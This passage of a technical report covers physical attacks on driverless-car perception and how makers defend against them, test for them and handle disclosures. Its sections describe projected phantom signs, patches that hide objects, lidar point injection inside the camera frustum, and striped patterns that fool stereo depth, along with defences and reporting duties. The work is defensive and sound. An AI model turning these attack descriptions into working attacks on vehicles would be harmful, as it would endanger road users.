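An infrared-blocking filter in the lens is probably the cheapest defence. If it lets through 1% of the infrared light, an attacker needs a lamp 100 times as strong for the same effect. The main camera in the near-infrared attack on traffic signs had no such filter. But the filter also removes infrared light that would help the camera at night, and it does not stop projector attacks, which use visible light.

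The exposure software can limit how far one bright spot darkens the whole frame. A global-shutter sensor, which exposes all its lines at once, avoids the stripes that flickering lamps and pulsed lasers leave, though it usually costs more and may be noisier in the dark. A strong enough beam saturates either kind of sensor, so the car also has to detect when the image is unusable.

*Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for laser attacks that runs in real time on a compact computer, with an accuracy of over 90%. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a car could use it, because at 30 frames per second, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary frames would raise 18 false alarms a minute.

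Damage to the lens is easy to overlook. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that small scratches can bias a model's estimates of distance. Software can look for marks that stay in the same place in the picture while the scene moves, but raindrops and dirt also stay in place, so the check will cause false alarms in bad weather.

### Training on attacked examples

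In adversarial training, the developer adds attacked pictures with the correct labels to the training data. This adds no processing time to the finished product.

Lovisotto and colleagues tested adversarial training in 2021 against SLAP, their projector attack on stop signs. In their dimmest setting, it cut one sign classifier's miss rate from 99.96% to 20.23% of frames, and another's from 100% to 0.06%. In brighter light, at 300 lux, it lowered the first classifier's miss rate by only 8 percentage points. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell from 98.47% to 98.08% and from 95.9% to 95.55%, or about one extra error in every 250 to 290 signs.

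These tests favoured the defence, because the researchers replayed videos of patterns they had computed for the original classifiers. An attacker with access to the retrained model would compute new patterns for it. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested the defence against such an attacker.

They also tried resizing and padding each picture at random to disrupt the pattern. SLAP patterns are already designed to withstand such changes, so this stopped almost no attacks. At 600 lux it raised one classifier's miss rate by almost 39 percentage points, because the classifier performed badly on the resized pictures.

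Both classifiers were small and are now old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. Newer figures are hard to compare. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists a best result of 47% for one training method, tested on pictures of traffic lights, and 92.2% for a method that masks pixels, tested on other datasets. A maker therefore has to retrain its own model and measure both its errors under attack and its ordinary errors.

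### Detectors of suspicious input

Another defence looks for signs of an attack in the picture. SentiNet, a detector from 2020, finds the region that most influenced the model's answer, pastes it onto ordinary pictures and checks whether their labels change, as they often do when the region contains a sticker computed to fool the model. SLAP got past SentiNet in over 95% of frames because its projection covers the whole sign and leaves no small region that stands out.

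A newer and much broader evaluation deals with patches that hide people. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested nine such defences on 11 object detectors. They used average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards a detector for finding the people in a picture without reporting people who aren't there. Without a defence, the average score under attack was 30.7. These are five of the nine results:

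| Defence | How it works | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | A generative model picks out regions unlike ordinary pictures | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | A segmentation model outlines patches and removes them | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | A second detector finds patches | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | Software smooths areas with abrupt changes | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Zmask | Software looks for known properties of patches | 56.7 | 6.4 |

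PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car, while NutNet was among the fastest. But adding NutNet to the detector YOLOv7 made it perform worse, lowering the average score from 65.1 to 63.7. NAPGuard was the best at locating patches, yet NutNet stopped more attacks, so a supplier's figure for patches found is a poor guide to how many attacks its defence will stop.

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them at 3, 6 and 9 metres. The defences did worst when the camera faced the patch nearly head-on, and they improved as the light became brighter. A maker that tests only in bright light or from the side will therefore overrate them. Adaptive attacks got past many of the defences, although those that used complex or partly random models resisted them better.

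### Certified defences against patches

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no patch within stated limits can change the answer for a given picture. PatchCleanser, the usual point of comparison, covers part of the picture with a blank mask, runs the model to get a label, and repeats this with the mask in other positions. With enough positions, at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. PatchCleanser then adds a second mask, so its running time grows with the square of the number of positions.

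Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, use a single round of masks, arranged so that k of them fully cover any possible patch. A mask M pixels wide fully covers a patch p pixels wide only if the patch's centre lies within a strip M − p pixels wide. For a square picture L pixels wide, with k = m², the number of masks is:

N = ⌈mL/(M − p)⌉²

The brackets mean rounding up. If the picture is 224 pixels wide, the patch 32, the mask 80 and k is 4, the method needs 10 × 10 = 100 masks. At 30 frames per second, the model would have to run 3,000 times a second.

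If all the answers agree, the software accepts them. If they differ and one label appears exactly k times, it returns that label, on the assumption that a mask hid the patch in those k pictures. As described, this rule seems to have a gap, because a patch that changed the answer in exactly k of the other pictures would make the software return the wrong label. A maker should have this point in the proof checked before relying on it. Lyu and colleagues report up to 13.4% better certified accuracy than PatchCleanser, with almost no loss on ordinary pictures.

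A weaker guarantee is that the system will either answer correctly or raise an alert. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports this guarantee for patches covering 2% of the picture. Its method gave the guarantee for 70.1% of photographs in the ImageNet collection with one type of model and 73.6% with another, compared with 64.9% and 55.9% for several earlier methods. Settings that extend the guarantee to more pictures also tend to raise more false alerts.

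The limits on the patch matter as much as these percentages. The guarantee covers one sticker that takes up 2% of the picture, which is a square with sides of about 8.5 centimetres if a sign 60 centimetres wide fills the picture. A second sticker can void the guarantee, and *MRCert* (2026) notes that several versions of PatchCURE, a leading masking defence, cannot handle two patches. A projection over the whole sign also falls outside the guarantee.

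Most of this work concerns classifiers. For detectors, the 2025 survey describes DetectorGuard, which certifies some objects against patches meant to hide them and lowers performance on ordinary pictures by less than 1%.

### Agreement over time and with a map

The tracker can accept an object only after it has been detected in several frames. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper on tracking, note that this makes attacks on detection alone less effective. At 30 frames per second, waiting for five frames takes about 0.17 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres.

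Requiring an object to be detected in several consecutive frames helps against appearing attacks but makes hiding attacks easier, since the attacker only has to interrupt the run of detections. Storing every sign the car detects has the opposite drawback of making appearing attacks easier. The maker can set different rules for different objects, for example by accepting a pedestrian after two frames and a higher speed limit only after twenty.

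A car can easily check speed limit signs against a map. If the map gives a limit of 30 and the camera detects 80, the car can follow the lower limit. However, the map may be out of date, and it will not include new roadworks. If an attacker hides a temporary 30 sign on a road with a normal limit of 80, the map will still show 80 and the check will miss the attack.

### Does a second type of sensor solve the problem?

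Adding a lidar or a radar is a common defence against camera attacks, and there is good evidence for it. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on the camera alone had limited effect on vehicles with several sensors, and proposed a monitor that checks for disagreement between the sensors. Cameras can also help protect against lidar attacks. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that the known methods of injecting false lidar points could not disrupt perception that combined lidar with a camera.

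Hallyburton and colleagues then designed an attack for the combined system. A camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly, so a car in the picture could be anywhere in a pyramid-shaped region, or "frustum", in front of the lens. False lidar points inside that region are consistent with the camera image. According to Duke University's *WARNING: Objects in Driverless Car Sensors May Be Closer Than They Appear* (2022), a few false points in front of or behind a nearby car can shift its apparent position by several metres. Three specialised defences, CARLO, SVF and ShadowCatcher, failed to detect the attack, according to Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*.

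Cao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in the poster *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, shaped a single physical object to evade both sensors at once. Their work challenges the usual assumption that at least one sensor will escape an attack. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026) also attacked both sensors, combining infrared light with false lidar points, but only in a simulation.

Some attacks on lidar need no electronics. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used inexpensive mirrors. In *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, Laskov (2026) reports that researchers from Munich presented an attack at the VehicleSec conference in August 2026 that uses a particular tape over the lidar or the camera. Someone has to touch the car to apply the tape, but both sensors are within reach on a parked vehicle, and Laskov doubts that drivers check them. A robotaxi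 operator could inspect the sensors at the depot each day. A private owner won't, so the car would have to check each sensor's readings against known objects when it starts.

Zhang and colleagues point out that newer lidars are harder to fool, that attackers can inject only a limited number of points within a narrow angle, and that faking an object closer than 5 metres is still difficult.

A second sensor makes it much harder, but not impossible, to fake or hide an obstacle. It does little for road signs, since radar cannot read a speed limit. The maker has to decide what the car does when the sensors disagree, and testers have to attack both sensors together.

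### Striped patterns and stereo cameras

Duke University suggested in 2022 that cars might need optical 3D capabilities to resist the frustum attack. A stereo camera is one way to provide them. It has two lenses a short distance apart, and its software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted. If f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the lenses and d the shift, the depth is:

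Z = f × B / d

Suppose f × B is 84 and a car's rear panel shifts by 12 pixels, which puts it 7 metres away. If someone covers the panel with stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the pictures also match at shifts of 8 and 16 pixels, so the software may wrongly place the car 10.5 or 5.25 metres away.

In *Illusion of Depth*, published in September 2026, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues exploited this weakness with simple repeating patterns that can be designed without machine learning. They traced the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and calibrate the two pictures. They tested the patterns on two widely used matching algorithms, three deep-learning models, a model that combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and Intel's RealSense D435. On the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

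University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a checkerboard-like pattern that researchers projected onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it seem closer than it was. In a driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. In simulation, the attack could work at up to 40 km/h. Making an obstacle seem 20 metres farther away is potentially more dangerous, because the car may brake too late. However, the 20-metre figure describes an error in the camera's output, whereas the driving result concerns needless braking.

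Existing defences did not help, so Bhupathiraju and colleagues proposed one that uses the similarity scores from the matching step. On a repeating pattern, several shifts score almost equally well. Software can recognise this and avoid choosing a false depth. For the deep-learning models, the researchers changed the models themselves instead of adding training pictures. They tested these defences in simulation and on a real vehicle. Before adopting them, a maker would want to know how often they reject correct depths on ordinary fences and railings, and whether a slightly uneven pattern gets past them.

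Fences also matter because the same errors can happen naturally, according to Sara Rampazzi, who led the research. That makes the errors a safety problem even if nobody attacks, so a maker can justify the fix without estimating how many attackers there are.

An earlier study, *DepthVanish* (2025), shows that repetition alone is not always enough. A simple repeated patch on an object 7 metres away produced an estimate of 7.1 metres, and the researchers had to optimise the pattern before it worked. The two studies used different patterns and set-ups, so a maker can't assume that its own camera is either safe or vulnerable. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale* (2026), Zhao, Huai and colleagues also misled stereo models, using computed textures on physical objects.

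### Slowing down when in doubt

When the other checks disagree, the product can fall back on a cautious action, such as slowing down or stopping. This works even against attacks nobody has thought of, as long as some check detects a problem, but it doesn't help if all the sensors make the same error.

An attacker can aim to trigger the fallback itself. Rampazzi warned that unexpected hard braking endangers the vehicles behind. Gentle slowing is safer but takes longer. At 2 metres per second squared, a car needs 2.8 seconds to slow from 50 to 30 km/h. The maker should therefore reserve hard braking for cases with strong evidence, and limit how long an unresolved alarm can delay the vehicle.

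### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Testers often collect published adversarial patches, switch on the defence and count how many still work. This only tests the defence against attackers who don't know about it. Once the product is on sale, an attacker can buy one, find out which patterns it rejects and design a different one.

In an adaptive test, the tester attacks the recognition model and the defence together. Let J be the error the attacker wants from the model, and let D be the detector's suspicion score. Instead of maximising J alone, the tester looks for a pattern that maximises

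J − λD

λ is the weight the tester gives to avoiding detection. If the defence contains a step with no usable gradient, such as a yes-or-no filter, the tester can replace that step with a smooth approximation or search for an attack by trial and error.

The team should first confirm that the attack works with the defence switched off, as face-recognition laboratories do with their fakes. It should then make the attack steadily stronger, with a larger patch or a brighter lamp. If the attack never succeeds, the test itself is probably faulty. Finally, the team should print or project the patterns that worked best and repeat the test with the real camera.

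Good adaptive attacks exploit the assumptions behind a defence. In *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection*, Ishizue, Rampazzi and Sugawara (2026) studied systems that use an infrared depth sensor to tell a real scene from a photograph of one. They used an inexpensive optical filter to show the colour camera one scene and the depth sensor another, so each received a plausible view.

In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues faked the shadows that objects leave in lidar data and reported a defence with a 100% success rate. A perfect score still calls for suspicion, so a maker would need to test the defence against attacks designed to get around it before relying on it.

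### A worked choice for a shuttle bus

Suppose a maker of driverless shuttle buses can add one defence this year. The bus has a stereo camera and a top speed of 30 km/h. The maker could add a patch detector, which blanks out suspicious parts of the picture, or a radar check, which lets either sensor alone slow the bus gently but requires both to agree before the bus brakes hard.

The team runs 100 adaptive attacks of each kind, using soft dummies on a closed track. All the figures are illustrative:

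| Measure | No defence | Patch detector | Radar check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a dummy that a patch hides from the camera | 80% | 50% | 15% |
| Brakes hard for a projected pedestrian | 90% | 85% | 5% |
| Brakes hard for stripes on a parked car | 70% | 70% | 5% |
| False alarms per 1,000 km | None | 2 | 6 |
| Added delay | None | 70 ms | 200 ms |
| Distance travelled during the delay at 30 km/h | None | 0.6 m | 1.7 m |

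In an earlier test with published patches, the detector had cut collisions with the dummy to 10%. If the team had stopped testing then, it would probably have bought the detector, which is faster and raises fewer false alarms.

A fleet of 50 buses that each cover 40,000 km a year would have 4,000 false alarms a year with the patch detector and 12,000 with the radar check. Even with 20 real attacks a year, over 99% of alarms would be false, so the consequences of a false alarm matter more than how many there are. The radar check makes the bus slow down gently, while the patch detector blanks out part of the picture, which may contain a real person.

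The longer delay is acceptable at 30 km/h. If the radar alone detects a person, the bus needs about 17 metres to stop gently, plus 1.7 metres for the delay, so it can stop in time if the radar detects people reliably at 25 metres. At 50 km/h the bus would need about 51 metres, and the same defence could fail.

The maker should choose the radar check and then attack it again, this time with a metal reflector behind the projected pedestrian so that the radar also detects an object there. Suppose the bus now brakes hard in 60% of runs. The maker could reasonably accept that risk in its threat analysis, because the attacker has built something close to a dummy, and a bus ought to brake for a dummy. It should not accept hitting 15% of the hidden dummies, so it should lower the speed limit to 20 km/h wherever people cross and run those tests again.

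## Handling reports and incidents after release

Testing before release will not uncover every physical attack, so a maker should expect outsiders to find some. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a weakness privately and waits to publish until the maker has had time to fix it. The maker then has to reproduce the failure, rate its severity, fix it, retest the product and agree with the researcher on what to publish.

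Software companies developed the routine for handling reports to deal with faults in code. But a camera can misread a doctored sign even when its code works as the developers intended, and makers have sometimes replied to such reports that there is nothing to fix.

### What Tesla and Mobileye told researchers

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports that stickers on the road led a Tesla into the oncoming lane and that an image in front of the windscreen switched on its wipers. The researchers also broke into the car's software and steered it with a gamepad. Tesla replied that it had fixed the main vulnerability behind the gamepad attack before the researchers reported it. It called the lane stickers "not a real-world concern", saying that a driver can take over with the wheel or brakes at any time and should always be ready to do so.

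The Register (2019) could not establish whether Tesla had fully fixed the lane and wiper flaws. Tesla praised the research but ruled that it did not qualify for a bug bounty, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*. Enrique Dans, an outside academic, agreed in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* that the lane flaw was not a bug, though he thought Tesla might still improve the car's behaviour.

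The researchers who projected images of pedestrians and road signs were in touch with Mobileye and Tesla from May to October 2019. They told Threatpost, for its article *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, that Mobileye saw "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest", because its system had been shown a picture of a street sign and had reported a street sign. Tesla declined to comment on a car whose configuration the researchers had changed. The researchers had switched on an experimental stop-sign feature, but said this did not affect the car's braking for a projected person or its swerve towards oncoming traffic. Both replies come from the researchers' account, and neither company had answered Threatpost when it published the article.

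In the third case, a strip of tape on a speed limit sign made a camera read 35 as 85. McAfee told Tesla on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October, and waited 90 days before publishing. Both companies were grateful, but neither had plans to fix the existing system. A Mobileye spokesperson suggested that the altered sign would fool a human too, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*. The company did not consider tricking the camera an attack, and said autonomous vehicles would also rely on maps and other technology.

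Some of these reasons are good. A device that only warns the driver can do little harm with a false speed limit, as Boing Boing's *Autonomous vehicles fooled by drones that project too-quick-for-humans road-signs* (2019) conceded while criticising Mobileye. Tesla could fairly refuse to answer for an unreleased feature. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues agreed in *Phantom of the ADAS* that the code was sound, writing that phantoms are "definitely not bugs" but reflect a fundamental flaw in models that never learned to tell real objects from fake ones.

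The other reasons are weaker. A driver can't easily check the car's reading of a sign that appears for an eighth of a second. Showing the taped sign to a few dozen drivers would easily test the claim that people would misread it too, and McAfee reported that many people who saw it did not notice any alteration. Mobileye's point about maps applies to future vehicles, but the Tesla in the test accelerated based on the camera's reading. Even if a supplier's camera is harmless as a warning device, a carmaker may connect it to the cruise control.

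### Who replies, and who stays anonymous

Many companies reply slowly to vulnerability reports or don't reply at all. Bo Li of the University of Illinois told 32 companies that develop or test autonomous vehicles about a possible vulnerability. By 8 April 2021, 12 had replied and started investigating, according to a slide in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023). The count doesn't show how long the other 20 had had to reply.

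Wang and colleagues tested sign recognition in four production cars and informed all four makers. Under an agreement with the companies, they concealed which cars they had tested by listing five models (a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra, a Mazda CX-30 and a Hyundai Tucson), one of which was a decoy.

Anonymity keeps attackers from knowing which car to target, and companies may talk more freely if a report won't embarrass them. But one of the tested cars missed two altered stop signs every time, and the owners of all five models can't tell whether it is theirs. Anonymity also leaves the makers of the three cars that resisted every attack under suspicion, along with the maker of the decoy, which the researchers never tested. An anonymity agreement that expired once the maker had fixed the car, or after a year at the latest, would have protected the company for as long as was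 justified.

### Whether a bounty programme covers the attack

A bug-bounty programme pays for reports that fall within its written scope. The scope often also determines whether the company promises not to sue the researcher, so it matters even to researchers who don't want the money.

No industry-wide rule determines whether physical attacks on cars, robotaxis, drones or cameras are in scope for vulnerability reports. Many reporting programmes exclude attacks that require physical access to a user's device, a standard exclusion on the bounty platform HackerOne. This covers taping over a lens, but researchers can't tell from the wording whether a report about a poster on a wall, which requires no such access, will count. Google's 2023 reward criteria for its AI products were more precise. They covered inputs that reliably make a model misclassify something in a security control, and excluded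 wrong answers that couldn't plausibly lead to harm.

Tesla's refusal to pay dates from 2019, and companies revise these terms often. Researchers should read the current version and save a copy before they start testing.

A maker could settle most of this with a short policy that accepts reports of any physical attack that changes what an unmodified production model does, excludes tests on public roads, and bases payment on the harm the product could cause. A maker that doesn't want to pay for such reports should still provide an address for them, because they may describe dangerous failures.

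### Intake and reproduction

Researchers who find a weakness often can't find the right person to report it to. *RollBack* (2022), a study of car key fobs, reports that its researchers did not know whom to contact. They also expected the makers to ask which vehicles were vulnerable, a question their small experiment could not answer. The chip supplier NXP took the report seriously and confirmed the weakness in a video meeting. Members of Auto-ISAC, the car industry's group for sharing security information, also acknowledged it before the researchers presented it in public.

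Zimmer and colleagues reported their infrared attack and a proposed defence to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and the sensor maker OnSemi. They had tested only open-source models, so the companies learned only that the attack might work on their products. A company that waits for proof on its own camera before acting leaves the next test to someone else. By contrast, *Banshee* (2026) describes an attack that uses sound to make a drone's camera follow the wrong target. It includes successful attacks on a commercial drone, so the vendor had a failure to reproduce.

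Whoever receives the report should ask what the finished product did, which software version it ran, and how many runs worked and how many failed. The maker also needs the light level, the distances, the speed, the results with an unaltered object, and the original print.

Ten failed attempts to reproduce an attack are still consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%, so the team should invite the researcher to watch, or at least to check the set-up from photographs, before it closes the report.

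A weakness in a shared model affects more than one company. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes sending details and possible countermeasures both to the maintainers of the affected models and to companies. A supplier that sells one camera to six car makers should tell all six about a weakness in it at about the same time. Otherwise, the first car maker to publish a fix also shows attackers what to try on the other five.

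### Severity scores and public identifiers

CVSS scores suit these weaknesses as badly as the CVSS-based feasibility formula does. Suppose a sticker lets an attacker control what a camera reports, requires no skill to use and affects nothing else. Under version 3.1, the weakness scores 4.6 out of 10 if the team classifies the route of attack as physical and 6.5 if the team classifies it as adjacent. Nassi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could show phantoms by hacking an internet-connected billboard. A team could classify that as a network attack and score it 7.5.

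These figures are the same whether the camera counts shoppers or steers a car. Version 4.0, published in 2023, can account for the risk of injury, but only in optional parts of the score. The maker will get a more useful rating from the impact scale in its own threat analysis.

The CVE catalogue (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each listed weakness a public number, so that companies and customers can tell whether they are discussing the same one. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), which draws on the interviews with 28 organisations mentioned earlier, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues asked researchers to register machine-learning weaknesses in a system of this kind. They added that nobody knew how to score these weaknesses, and that companies had no way to scan their own systems for known ones.

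In March 2020 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and makers handle disclosures, published note VU#425163 on the whole class of attacks. The center warned that an attacker who can influence the input can force arbitrary errors in classifiers trained by gradient descent, as almost every model in this field is. It located the weakness in the algorithm rather than in any one product, and knew of no specific practical solution.

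The note officially recognized the problem, but a fleet operator can't use it to find out which vehicles need an update. That requires an entry for the weakness in a particular product and version. Physical attacks can have such entries. In 2021 Apple published CVE-2021-30863, which said that a 3D model of an enrolled user's face might unlock Face ID, and fixed the weakness with retrained models that were better at detecting fakes. Weaknesses that cause vehicles to misread road signs rarely get entries, partly because a maker that issues its own CVE numbers normally decides first whether a report describes a vulnerability.

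### Fixing, retesting and publishing

Nassi and colleagues point out that adding an "if" statement can't patch a phantom. That is true of the recognition model, but a simple rule elsewhere in the car can sometimes remove the danger. For example, a rule could prevent the cruise control from speeding up on a camera reading alone.

If the car stores the signs it detects, a fix for a hiding attack only has to restore detection briefly, but a fix for an appearing attack has to prevent false detections throughout the approach.

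Old hardware limits a maker's options. Teslas with the camera McAfee tested could not be upgraded to the newer hardware. McAfee also tried a 2020 vehicle with a later Mobileye camera, which did not appear vulnerable, but it described this testing as very limited. If a car can't run a better model, the maker can still restrict the feature that acts on the camera's reading, or switch it off and tell owners why.

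Retraining is also difficult because it can change the model's answer to any picture. Siva Kumar and colleagues could find no settled way to confirm that a patched model performs as well as the old one and no longer has the weakness. A maker can partly check this by replaying recorded drives through both versions. Suppose that in 10,000 ordinary approaches, the new version finds 30 signs the old one missed and misses 12 the old one found. The new version is better on average, but someone should review those 12 misses before release in case they are concentrated in a dangerous setting, such as school zones at dusk.

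After a fix, the maker should retest the new model with the original object, new patterns computed against that model, and earlier attacks it had already fixed. Retesting with only the original object mostly shows that the maker added it to the training data.

McAfee's 90-day waiting period is common for software, but a maker that has to collect pictures, retrain, repeat its track tests and notify an approval authority may need longer. The *Banshee* researchers plan to release full details only after mitigations exist, which gives the vendor time but sets no date. It might be better to disclose that the weakness exists and publish advice for users after 90 days, and hold back the pattern files until most products have the update, with a final date for both.

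### Telling an attack from an ordinary mistake

Phantoms leave no evidence at the scene, as Nassi and colleagues note, so the product's own records may be all an investigator has. Event data recorders, which new cars in the EU must have, store things like speed and braking around a crash but no camera pictures. Regulation 155 requires vehicle types to support the forensic analysis of attempted and successful attacks, without listing what to record. A reasonable list for a camera would be:

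| Record | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Every frame around the event, with little or no compression | Stripes, brief images and fine patterns that compression can erase |
| Exposure time, gain and HDR mode | A sudden light source, or glare from the sun |
| Labels and confidence scores for each frame | Whether the error appeared abruptly or grew slowly |
| Radar, lidar and map data | Whether anything else confirmed the object |
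| Text the model read, and the action it chose | Whether a written sign changed the decision |
| Time, place, weather, software and model version | Whether other vehicles had the same error there |

Full video is too large to keep. An 8-megapixel camera that stores 12 bits per pixel at 30 frames per second produces 360 megabytes a second, or 7.2 gigabytes in 20 seconds. The product can hold the most recent video in a short buffer, overwrite it continuously, and save it only after hard braking, a disagreement between sensors or a driver's intervention. An attack that hides an object may trigger none of these, so the software should also save the buffer when it doesn't detect a sign that is on its map.

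A single record seldom proves intent, but records from the whole fleet can come close to proving it. Suppose the cameras normally miss a certain stop sign once in 200 passes, and 400 cars pass it in a day. The maker would expect about two misses. If there are 90, all since Tuesday morning and in every kind of light, something at that junction has changed. Errors from low sun, by contrast, tend to follow the time of day and occur at many junctions. The cause of the 90 misses might be a patch on the sign or a new branch in front of it, so someone has to inspect the site.

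No general rule sets how long to keep such records. Thirty days seems enough for events that nobody has reported and no analyst has flagged. The maker should keep records linked to a report until it has released and retested the fix, and records linked to an injury for as long as someone can bring a claim. In the EU, that is normally up to ten years after the sale. The pictures show faces and number plates, so data protection law gives the maker a reason to delete other records on time.

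### Reporting duties and deadlines

A maker may have to tell the authorities long before it understands what happened. The duties start at different events:

| Duty | What starts it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a vulnerability in the product, or a severe security incident | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix is available (one month after the fuller notice for an incident) |
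| UN Regulation 155 | The maker's monitoring, including new attacks | At least once a year, sooner if relevant |
| US crash reporting order | Certain crashes with automated driving or driver assistance in use in the last 30 seconds | Five days for the most serious crashes, as amended in June 2025 |
| US recall law | The maker decides that a safety defect exists | Five working days |

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026. It covers products already on the market, but not type-approved cars. A researcher's report doesn't trigger the duty, because the recitals exclude weaknesses found in good-faith testing. If a burglar uses a printed pattern to hide from a security camera, the maker's duty to report depends on whether the camera's error counts as a vulnerability. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a "cyber threat" can exploit, and EU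 law defines a cyber threat to include any action that could disrupt a system or harm its users. A printed pattern probably qualifies as one. A maker that is unsure loses little by sending the 24-hour warning.

Under Regulation 155, a published attack on road signs belongs in the maker's annual report if the maker treats the attack as a relevant threat, as the earlier discussion of Annex 5 suggests it should. The maker must also respond to threats within a "reasonable" time, but the regulation doesn't specify a number of days.

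The US order applies regardless of what caused the crash, so it covers a serious collision caused by a projected image of a pedestrian, but not an incident in which the vehicle only brakes hard. NHTSA has amended the order three times, so a company should check the version in force.

Recall law is the hardest to apply. In 2021 Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after a software update because they could brake without cause, so needless braking can be a defect even when nobody has attacked the car. A maker could argue that a car has no defect if it brakes needlessly only for a criminal's poster. That argument would be much weaker if the car also braked for ordinary advertisements, which is a good reason to test for this when reproducing a reported attack.

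### One report, from first email to retested update

Suppose a university team reports that a poster on a bus shelter makes a car detect a stop sign and brake hard. The car is on sale in Europe and the United States, and its camera and recognition model come from a supplier. The figures are invented, and the dates assume that the carmaker and the supplier both act quickly.

| Day | Car maker | Camera supplier |
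|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Acknowledges the report, asks for the original poster and raw video, searches fleet records for similar braking, and tells the supplier | Confirms receipt and keeps a copy of the affected model |
| 10 | Reproduces the attack on a closed track: hard braking in 18 of 30 runs, and in none of 30 with an ordinary poster | Replays the recordings and finds the same error in cameras sold to two other makers; tells both |
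| 15 | Rates the harm as severe and updates the threat analysis | States which software versions are affected |
| 30 | Notifies the approval authority and releases an interim rule: no hard braking for a stop sign unless the map shows one | Checks that the rule works with the camera's output |
| 60 | Receives the retrained model | Delivers it with test results, including ordinary signs |
| 60–85 | Retests the whole car | Computes new posters against the new model for the maker to use |
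| 90 | Publishes a summary with the researchers, without the poster file | Publishes its own notice for other customers |
| 110 | Notifies the authority and releases the new model | Supports the other two makers' updates |

In the retest, the original poster causes no hard braking in 60 runs, which puts the true rate below about 5% with 95% confidence. The new posters still make the camera report a stop sign in 9 of 60 runs, but the map rule prevents hard braking every time. The maker had planned to remove this interim rule but should therefore keep it. Under the rule, the car will no longer brake hard for a real temporary stop sign that the map lacks, and the maker has to tell drivers so.

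If a driver in Ohio reports on day 40 that the car braked beside a strange poster and was hit by a van, the maker has to change its plan. It has to find out within days whether driver assistance was in use and whether anyone went to hospital, because those facts may start the crash-reporting deadline. It should save the car's records before the buffer overwrites them and ask local police to photograph and keep the poster. It also has to reconsider whether the car has a safety defect, and write down when and why it decided.

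The supplier will retrain the model again the following year, perhaps to recognise a new type of school bus. The contract should require the supplier to tell the maker when it does this. The maker should then test the new version against the posters before accepting it, since retraining may undo the earlier fix.
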